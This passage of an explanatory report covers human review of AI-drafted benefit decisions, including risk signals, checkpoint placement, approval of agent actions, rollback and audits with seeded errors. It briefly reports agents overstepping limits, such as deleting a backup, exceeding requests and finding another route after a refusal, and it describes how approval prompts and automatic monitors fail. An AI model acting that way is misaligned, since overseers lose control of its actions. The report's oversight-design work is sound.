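of the outputs must be held back. For the benefits office and a target of 1%, this is 3.9%, or about 39 drafts a month, all of which would have to be faulty. The signal in the example is less precise. After it flags 200 drafts, 1.2% of the rest are still faulty, so the office would have to review more.

The method also assumes exchangeability, which means that new cases and calibration cases are statistically interchangeable, as if all came from one shuffled pile. A new benefit rule or a different mix of claimants breaks this assumption. When Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another on which the model's error rate was above the target, 14 of 16 missed the target. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring for such changes and recalculating the threshold. The calculation is quick, but it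 would require the office to have newly checked drafts.

### Errors made with high confidence

Uncertainty signals tend to miss errors that the model makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested such signals on models' answers to questions about financial documents, using each signal to select 20% of the answers for review. Signals based on the models' output caught 7% to 25% of the confidently wrong answers, while random selection would have caught 20%. Small classifiers that read the models' internal states caught 26% to 40%, but most commercial model providers don't give access to those states.

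An AI reviewer may miss these errors too, because different models often make the same ones. Suppose a benefit rule changes, neither model has the new rule, and this adds 30 wrong decisions a month to the unflagged drafts. Caseworkers would still find about 27 errors in the flagged drafts, so a manager who counted only those would conclude that nothing had changed.

The office therefore has to keep reading a random sample of the drafts that the signal didn't flag. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, a study of a database of cancer mutations, a model checked each claim three times and flagged it unless all three answers supported the entry. The researchers then read random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims.

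If the benefits office read 50 unflagged drafts a month, it would have a 92% chance of including at least one faulty draft in the first month after the rule change, though its checkers would have to know the new rule to recognize the fault. In a normal month, the chance would be only 46%. A sample without errors would then be weak evidence that the signal works, because it would be compatible with up to about 46 faulty drafts among the 800. The office would need about six months of clean samples to show that fewer than 1% of the unflagged drafts were faulty. The signal in the example would probably fail that test because it leaves 1.2% faulty.

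## Where to place checks in a multi-step process

The benefits office reviews each draft after the model has finished it. It could also review the work earlier, for example after the model has read the documents but before it picks a rule. A check at the end covers every step, while an early check can catch an error before later steps build on it or hide it.

### Inspection on a production line

Factories face the same choice when a product passes through a series of machines. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018) describe two extremes in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning*. Inspecting after every stage finds faults quickly but may cost more than it saves. Inspecting only the finished product is cheaper, but a fault from the first stage can mean repeating all the others. Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) showed that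 the cheapest plan is generally to inspect either every item or none at each point, as in Deming's rule.

The best number of checkpoints depends on how reliable the steps are. *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit* (Raviv, 2012) models a production line where each checkpoint sends faulty items back to the previous checkpoint, and the machines repeat the steps in between. If the probability that all those steps succeed is P, an item goes through them 1/P times on average. In a process with 20 steps that each fail 5% of the time, the machines perform an average of 56 steps per finished item with one checkpoint at the end, and 26 with a checkpoint after every fifth step. If each step fails only 1% of the time, the averages are 24 and 21, so the three extra checkpoints save little work.

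Tang and Tang (1996), in *When to Inspect!*, suggest as rules of thumb that a factory should inspect after steps that often produce faults, and before steps that are costly, that cover up faults or that make them expensive to repair. Raviv gives the example of a circuit board, which is impractical to inspect once it is inside a laptop.

Such rules are only a starting point. Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, tested five of them and found that, for several, the condition meant to favor the rule did not predict how well it worked. The best plan can differ even between similar products. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, studied a Hewlett-Packard factory that put every board through three successive tests. In their model, the best plan for one type of board was to drop the second test, which would cut the cost of testing,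 repairs and missed faults by an estimated 20%. For another type, the best plan was to keep only the second test, which would cut that cost by an estimated 23%.

### What carries over to text

A finished draft can hide an earlier fault. For example, it may state a monthly income without showing the three payslips behind it. Errors are also easier to trace at an early stage. If the award is wrong, a reviewer has to work out which step failed, but a wrong figure in a list of extracted facts must come from the reading step. The office can then look for the cause. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006) point out in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* that removing faulty items does not improve the process that makes them.

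A factory loses material and machine time when it processes a faulty part, but a language model can usually redo the later steps quickly and cheaply. Early checks on text are therefore useful mainly for catching errors that the final reviewer would miss. Raviv also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is not true when a model's errors are systematic.

In a survey of 58 inspection models, Mandroli and colleagues found that models commonly assume customers always recognise a faulty product, but claimants often can't tell that a decision is wrong. More than half of the models also assume that inspectors make no mistakes. In *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982), Ballou and Pazer dropped this assumption and found that inspectors' error rates can change how many inspection points are best and where they should go.

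### An early check in the benefits office

Suppose final reviewers see only the finished draft, so they catch 30% of the model's errors in reading documents and 70% of its other errors. The model makes about 20 reading errors and 30 other errors a month, counting the rare claim with two errors twice. Reviewers miss 14 of the reading errors and 9 of the others, so about 2.3% of decisions are wrong.

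Now the office adds an early check. Before the model picks a rule, a caseworker spends two minutes comparing the extracted facts with the documents and catches 90% of the reading errors. Only two reading errors a month reach the draft, and about 1.0% of decisions are wrong. The time this saves per claim is

q × c × (1 − s) × (L − R)

where q is the rate of reading errors, c is the share that the early check catches, and s is the share that the final reviewer would have caught anyway. L and R are again the times needed to undo a wrong decision and to repair a draft. This gives 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 290, or about 3.7 minutes saved for the 2 minutes spent.

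The result depends heavily on s. If reading errors were as easy to see at the end as other errors, final reviewers would catch 70% of them, and the early check would save only 1.6 minutes. The early check saves more time than it takes only if final reviewers catch fewer than about 62% of reading errors. The table shows the monthly totals for both cases.

| Checks | Wrong decisions if final review catches 30% of reading errors | Staff hours | Wrong decisions if it catches 70% | Staff hours |
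|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final review only | 23 | 220 | 15 | 181 |
| Early check only | 32 | 196 | 32 | 196 |
| Both | 10 | 192 | 10 | 188 |

When reading errors are hard to see at the end, the two-minute early check alone takes less staff time than the six-minute final review alone, but it lets more wrong decisions through. When they are easy to see, the final review alone takes the least time. The office might still add the early check in that case, because it would prevent about five more wrong decisions a month, with a net increase of roughly 80 minutes of staff time for each one prevented.

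Showing each figure next to its payslip during the final review may take less time than the early check. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 77% of similar mistakes. If caseworkers caught the same share of reading errors with the payslips in view, the early check would take more time than it saved.

The calculation also assumes that final reviewers stay just as careful when they know a colleague has already checked the facts. If their catch rate for the other errors fell from 70% to about 51%, the early check would save no time.

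### Approving an agent's plan, actions or result

An agent can delete a file or send a message before there is any finished work to review. Its user can approve the plan before the agent starts, approve each action, or approve the result.

Approving the plan makes sense because planning errors become more common as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was moving a database and deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. A person who read those steps in a plan could have noticed that they were in the wrong order. Users also seem to review plans more critically than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to perform an action. Users will reject some plans because they prefer a different approach,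 so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

But a plan leaves many details open. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the allowed folders but did more than they were asked to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

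Asking users to approve each action works as a check only if they understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

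Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

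Approving only the result interrupts the user least. A team at Adobe lets an agent build and check web pages, and engineers review the finished code changes. This works when nothing important takes effect before the review. If an agent has already emailed a claimant, the review can reveal a mistake but not prevent it.

### Why more stops can catch less

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to perform an action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve without reading. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

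Loss of vigilance could explain the decline, but people who approve everything quickly also get through more requests, so the later figure may be lower partly because it includes proportionally more of them. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. People may be more careful with their own code, although Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

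Under the search formula, extra stops can reduce the catch rate even if people don't get tired, because they leave less time for each request. Suppose a user is willing to spend ten minutes per session on approvals, and κ, the average time needed to recognise a dangerous request, is 30 seconds. With ten requests, the user can spend a minute on each and has an 86% chance of catching a dangerous one. With 100 requests, the user has six seconds for each, and the chance falls to 18%. Attention is also easier to justify when there are few requests, because a larger share of them deserve it.

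An agent should therefore ask a person to approve fewer actions, and choose them by how much harm they could do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to sort them. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since programmers can review and reverse the edits. A separate model examines the remaining actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorised. The agent then looks for a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

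This automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

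Even a filter that misses 17% can help a person with limited time. If it reduced the 100 requests in the example to ten, the user would catch 86% of the dangerous requests that reached them, or about 72% of all dangerous requests, compared with 18% without the filter. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users may have little or no control over how such automatic reviewers decide.

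### Checkpoints and rollback

Another approach is to make mistakes easier to undo. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves an agent's files and its record of the conversation every time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint, restore both, and try again with a note about what went wrong.

The researchers tested the system on 82 engineering tasks. With rollback, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of them, compared with 62.2% when it could only carry on from its current state. In one task, a smaller model ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six files it was supposed to preserve. The model couldn't recreate their original contents without rollback, but with it, the model returned to the point just before the mistake and kept the repairs it had already made.

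When the system restored the conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rollback. Starting over throws away correct work. On a separate set of tasks, the agent succeeded 83.1% of the time with rollback, 78.7% when it carried on without it and 70.8% when it restarted.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried having another model review every action and reject unsafe ones. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed markedly fewer tasks this way than when it was allowed to carry on. The experiment measured completion, so it doesn't show whether the review prevented enough harm to justify the loss.

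Rollback does not find errors. In these experiments, automatic tests showed the agent which requirement it had failed, but a benefits office has no such test for a misread payslip. The system also can't reverse anything outside the agent's own files, such as a message or a request to another service.

Within those limits, rollback changes where a person should check. The break-even rate depends on L − R, the extra time it takes to deal with an error later instead of now. If a later check will reliably find the error and undoing it then takes no longer, L − R is zero and an earlier human check saves no time. The benefits office could therefore let an agent extract facts, calculate awards and rewrite drafts without human checks, but require a person's approval before it sends a letter or changes a payment. Holding payment changes for a day would leave more time for a rollback, but this would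 help only if someone looked for errors during that day.

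## Arranging the review so that errors are found

In the benefits office, 4.9% of drafts are faulty, and an error that escapes review takes 290 minutes longer to deal with than one a reviewer catches. Raising the catch rate by ten percentage points therefore saves 0.1 × 0.049 × 290, or about 1.4 minutes per draft. Reorganising the check to achieve this saves staff time if it adds less than 1.4 minutes to each review, and it also spares some claimants a wrong decision.

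### Who reviews

Anyone can compare an income figure with a payslip, but only someone who knows the current rules will notice that a draft applies an outdated one. The office could have junior staff check the figures and experienced caseworkers check the choice of rule.

Experience reduces the effect of wrong advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

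Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee a thorough check either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which scientists found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses inserted into manuscripts they reviewed. Training helped little. But reviewing a manuscript is open-ended, whereas the benefits office can list the figures and rules a caseworker has to check.

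Reviewers can also lose their skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that has an automatic checker and decides how much to invest in its staff's expertise. A better checker leaves less for people to find, so the organisation invests less in their expertise. In a numerical example, a stronger checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it fails, detection starts at 21.5%, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weaker checker. These figures come from a calculation, but caseworkers who only correct drafts could lose practice in a similar way, so the office could have them decide some claims without a draft.

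### Judging the case before seeing the draft

Caseworkers can also form their own view when a claim has a draft. They would start with the claimant's documents, as in the earlier procedure for finding omissions, but also note the rule and the result they expect. Any difference from the draft then shows them where to look.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", even when it appeared on the screen without their asking for it. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the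 effect but didn't remove it. A caseworker who would otherwise have asked a claimant for a missing document might similarly accept a draft that fills the gap.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who accepted little of it tended to read the task carefully first, while those who accepted more of it often skipped this step and copied whole paragraphs. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task first and to notice misinformation, so the study doesn't prove that reading first helps people notice it.

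Direct comparisons of the two orders are less encouraging. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, diagnoses were about equally accurate whether the clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. However, the AI was good at diagnosis, so the trial provides little evidence about how well people resist wrong advice.

If an independent judgment added three minutes to every review, it would have to raise the catch rate by 21 percentage points to save staff time overall. It is easier to justify for the 200 drafts that the office's risk signal flags. About one in five of those is faulty, so raising the catch rate by ten percentage points would save almost six minutes per draft, more than the three minutes added. The software should keep the draft hidden until the caseworker records a judgment, because people in a hurry will otherwise open the draft and copy its answer.

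### Explanations and source links

Many tools explain their answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. If it gives no path, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it draws the path, the person only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

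Even a poor model can help someone who can always tell whether its answer is right. If that person solves 80% of problems alone and the model is right only 10% of the time, the person will be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases when using the model.

Most explanations describe what influenced the model rather than helping people verify its answer. For example, an AI may highlight the phrases that led it to classify a film review as positive, but those phrases can sound positive even if the review ends by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence also did better than either alone. Fok and Weld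 decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

Some explanations let a reviewer verify only part of an answer. A path to one of three exits, for example, doesn't show that this exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. In the benefits office, a caseworker can confirm an income figure from a payslip, but to check that no other rule fits better than the chosen one, they would need to see the alternatives as well.

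Later evidence mostly supports the argument. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with a wrong answer | Share of participants' answers that agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 68.2% |
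| Explanation and links | 76.9% |

Explanations also raised agreement with correct answers, from 67.2% to 78.2%, so they made people more trusting whether or not the model was right. The exception, which fits Fok and Weld's theory, was explanations that contradicted themselves, so an attentive reader could see that something was wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this, and people agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

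Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and the links would probably have helped more if they had. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Part of that gap may be because careful people open more links. Links also made people more confident in their answers, including when the model was wrong. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports similar behaviour among 12 students who judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on or hovered over references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot.

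Links are more useful when they take no effort to follow. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) placed AI summaries of medical notes next to the originals. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note lit up. Twenty people answered questions about details that the summary had got wrong. They answered 12.5% of the questions correctly without the links and 70% with them. However, the questions directed them to the faulty details, which a reviewer would have to find without help. Experts also checked 159 of the links and found only 129 completely correct.

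A link also has to lead to enough text to check the output. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test with eight people in which one excerpt named a police officer as the reporting officer, but readers couldn't tell from it whether he had used force. The benefits office should therefore show the payslip line along with the date and the claimant's name, not just the number.

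One experiment is harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument. Doctors working on written cases corrected more of a language model's errors when it explained the reasoning behind its diagnosis. Fok and Weld could reply that doctors can verify medical reasoning step by step. But if researchers decide whether an explanation allowed verification only after seeing whether it helped, no result can contradict the argument.

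### Highlights and traffic lights

A tool can also highlight passages where the model seems uncertain, for example because its answers varied between samples. Highlighting directs attention to likely errors, but *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the rest. The unmarked text can still contain errors that the model makes confidently, so the screen should make clear that this text is unchecked.

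A warning can also apply to a whole recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such warnings in the trial of 72 doctors mentioned earlier, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating.

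According to the trial's registered plan, three models would each state how confident they were in the recommendation, and their average would set the colour:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%
- green only at 100%, with the standard safety warnings still on the screen

The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was rating recommendations from its own product.

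Assessors graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The scoring rules, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces from the trial registry, gave 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis and one point for smaller items, such as a finding that supported or opposed it. Across all six cases, the group with the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference in the three cases with sound recommendations, the gain in the three with faulty ones was about 15 percentage points.

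This is good evidence that warnings can improve decisions, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the trial can't show which of the two cues caused it. The traffic light may have mattered more, since *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a general warning lowered people's trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of its false statements.

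The cues may also work less well in ordinary use. Half of the recommendations in the trial were faulty, compared with 4.9% of drafts in the benefits office. If a light turned red for 80% of faulty drafts and 20% of sound ones, four out of five red lights in the trial would have been correct. In the benefits office, only about one in six would be, and caseworkers might start to ignore them. The researchers also inserted the trial's errors themselves. The rating models would probably be more confident that an error was correct if it was of a kind they also make.

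A green light on a faulty draft would encourage the caseworker to approve it. Requiring 100% confidence from three models makes such green lights rarer, but models tend to make the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. With the same degree of overlap, three models would be worth about 1.6 independent votes.

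A few wrong green lights can cancel the benefit of the correct warnings. Suppose caseworkers catch 70% of faulty drafts without a light, 80% of those with a red or orange light, and 20% of those with a green one. The light then lowers the overall catch rate if more than one in six faulty drafts (about eight a month) gets a green light. The office could avoid most of this risk by showing only warnings, although caseworkers may come to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

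### Prompts that require a reason

The software can also make reviewers stop and think by asking for a reason before they approve a draft. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to engage with it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that questions designed to prompt reasoning helped people recognise flawed claims in a model's answers. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that measures against over-reliance often make a tool harder and less pleasant to use, and Fok and Weld add that cognitive forcing takes more time and effort.

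The wording of the prompt probably matters a lot. A caseworker can answer "Why do you agree?" by paraphrasing the draft, but has to open the payslip to answer "What is the payment date on the latest payslip?" Requiring a reason only for rejections makes it easier to approve a draft than to reject it. Caseworkers who see the same question a hundred times a day will paste the same reply, so the office should use such prompts sparingly, for example when a draft would stop someone's only income.

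### Time and caseload

None of these measures works if reviewers don't have time for them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts and later corrects the errors it missed. The average time a draft waits before anyone starts on it is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per draft

where ρ is the share of the team's time that the work takes up, and c² measures how much the time per draft varies (the variance divided by the square of the average). In the benefits office, a draft takes 10.8 minutes on average, including later corrections. Most take 6 minutes, but about 1.5% take 306 because someone has to undo a wrong decision, so c² is about 11. If the work fills 80% of the team's time, a new draft waits behind about 4.4 hours of other work. At 95%, it waits behind about 21 hours. If every draft took exactly 10.8 minutes, the wait at 80% would be only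 22 minutes.

As the queue grows, each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the rational response is to let more drafts through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. But in the benefits office, this could make the backlog worse. By the search formula used earlier, cutting the review from 6 minutes to 3 would lower the catch rate from 70% to 45%. This would save 3 minutes now but add about 3.5 minutes of work later.

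The model is theoretical, but hospital staff describe similar pressure. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that second checks of medicines had become "performative at best", partly because nurses lacked the time and colleagues to do them properly. Familiarity also contributed, with one nurse saying of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

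The office can protect review time by limiting the number of drafts per caseworker. The limit has to account for all the work. Reviewing and repairing 1,000 drafts takes 106 hours a month, and undoing errors that escape review takes another 74. To keep the team at 80% of its capacity, the office needs about 224 hours of staff time a month. It also needs a rule for busy months. Leaving the lowest-risk drafts unread is better than skimming all of them, because managers then know which drafts nobody has checked.

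### Recording a correction

Beck and colleagues found that people report fewer errors when they also have to type the correct value, so reporting an error should take no more effort than approving the draft. Caseworkers could mark a wrong figure with one click and correct it afterwards, or pass the draft to a colleague for repair. A click alone doesn't record what was wrong, but a short menu with entries such as "wrong figure" and "wrong rule" would do so with little extra effort.

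### A second reader

If two reviewers each catch 70% of faulty drafts and work independently, both miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. The table shows what happens to the benefits office's 49 faulty drafts a month when the reviewers aren't independent.

| Arrangement | Catch rate of each reader | Joint catch rate | Faulty drafts missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 70% | 15 |
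| Two independent readers | 70% | 91% | 4 |
| Two readers who both overlook the same fifth of errors | 70% | 79% | 10 |
| Two readers who each rely on the other a little | 50% | 75% | 12 |
| Two readers who each rely on the other more | 45% | 70% | 15 |

In the third row, both readers are unable to recognise the same 20% of the errors, perhaps because nobody told them about a new rule, and each catches 87.5% of the rest. In the last row, the two readers together do no better than one careful reader.

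Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort in a group than they would alone. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested for this in two experiments where people searched images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two successive inspectors. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither made less effort than people working alone. When the marks were visible, the second inspector searched for less time than the first. Pairs still found more targets than single inspectors in both experiments. In an earlier study of document checking that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if the first was highly reliable, but not if the first was less reliable.

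Independent checks are rare in practice. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on medication checks, cites a study in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew the first one's result, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The second reader in the benefits office should therefore start from the claimant's documents and see the first reader's corrections only later.

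A second six-minute reading of every draft would save only about 3 minutes of later work per draft, so it would take more staff time than it saves. For the 200 flagged drafts, it would save about 12 minutes each. By the search formula, however, one person who reads for 12 minutes catches 91% of errors, the same share as two people who read for six minutes each. A second reader therefore helps more than a longer first reading only if the two readers notice different things, for example because one knows the rules for self-employment and the other knows the housing rules.

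A caseworker who checks an AI draft is a second reader who can see the first reader's work. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where radiologists reviewed marks made on mammograms by either an AI or another radiologist. The reviewing radiologists corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was an AI or a person, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. They also overturned the AI's errors more readily than a colleague's, mostly when the AI had marked something harmless. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes the AI. The results suggest that an office should label AI drafts clearly, even when a person has already edited them.

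Two readers will sometimes disagree, and whoever settles the disagreement can reject the right answer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested an AI as the second reader on past mammograms from 50,000 women in the British health service. Radiologists decided the cases where the two readings conflicted. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its correct warnings about cancers that doctors had found only later. In the benefits office, the person who decides between two readers should go back to the payslip or the rule, because picking the more convincing opinion would repeat the problem the second reader was meant to solve.

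## Testing the review, and tightening or reducing it

The benefits office can easily count its caseworkers' corrections, but the number depends on both the model's errors and the caseworkers' attention. They now correct about 34 drafts a month. If this fell to 10 after a model update, either explanation in the table would account for the drop.

| | Error rate | Catch rate | Faulty drafts a month | Corrected | Escaped |
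|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, careful review | 1.4% | 70% | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| No better model, careless review | 4.9% | 20% | 49 | 10 | 39 |

Requiring a minimum number of corrections wouldn't solve the problem. Some software teams consider an inspection poor if it finds too few defects, but Briand, El Emam and colleagues warn in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that inspectors may then look for just enough defects to pass. Asking caseworkers how sure they are wouldn't solve it either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent and felt confident while missing defects, because they ran only generic checks.

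### Auditing released decisions

The most direct test is to check a random sample of decisions after release. The auditors should not know what the caseworker changed. In a sample of 200, they can expect to find about one wrong decision if the review is careful and about eight if it is careless. A sample of 50 is a much weaker test because it has about a one in seven chance of containing no wrong decisions even when the review is careless.

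Suppose the auditors find 8 wrong decisions in 200, which suggests about 40 a month. If caseworkers corrected 10 drafts that month, they caught about 10 of 50 errors, or 20%. With sampling uncertainty, the catch rate is between roughly 11% and 36%, far below the assumed 70%. The auditors also find errors that caseworkers added to correct drafts. To separate these from the model's errors, the auditors have to look at the original drafts after reaching a verdict.

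Audits are comparable only if they use the same definition of an error. *One note in three* (2026) compares audits of AI-written medical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors. The auditors applied their own thresholds, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the software. In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate, and to log each time a person overrides the AI.

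Auditors miss errors too, so an audit tends to undercount the errors that got past review. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people who rechecked machine translations already marked for errors found more, even when the earlier marks were their own.

### Seeded errors

A manager can measure the catch rate by putting known errors into drafts that someone has already verified and mixing these drafts into the caseworkers' normal work. An audit of released decisions finds errors only after they have reached claimants. If caseworkers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%.

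*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends recording false alarms as well, and combines the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A caseworker who catches 70% of errors and queries 5% of sound drafts has a d′ of about 2.2. Another who catches 80% but queries 20% of sound drafts has a d′ of about 1.7. The second caseworker catches more errors but is worse at telling faulty drafts from sound ones.

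Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real baggage and records whether the screener reports them. European rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats.

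Real threats are probably harder to find. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they considered 34% unrealistic, including 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats but are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who score well also do well in certification tests.

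Undercover tests have produced much worse results. According to Fortune (2017), investigators carried mock weapons through American checkpoints, and a source put the failure rate at around 80%. The equipment and procedures were also at fault, so this figure isn't comparable to the 88%. But it does show that a high score on seeded images is weak evidence that the whole checkpoint works.

Seeded errors can be easier to catch than real ones, which leads an office to underestimate how many real errors escape review. Suppose caseworkers in a benefits office catch 70% of seeded errors and correct real errors in 34 drafts. The office would estimate that 34 / 0.7, or about 49, drafts were faulty and that 15 escaped. If caseworkers catch only half of the real errors, 68 drafts were faulty and 34 escaped. The office can reduce this risk by seeding mistakes the model has made in earlier drafts.

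The seeded errors should include every important kind, because practice with one kind may not help with another. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, planted targets followed by feedback raised detection of other rare targets from 68% to 76%. In another, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted. Omissions are easy to forget when choosing errors to seed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

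Unlike a gun projected into an image, a seeded error can lead to a wrong decision. If 20 errors were seeded each month and caseworkers caught 70% of them, six would reach claimants without a further safeguard. The software should therefore restore the verified draft before release, whatever the caseworker decides. Seeding errors in copies of closed claims would be safer still, although caseworkers might recognise the copies by their old dates.

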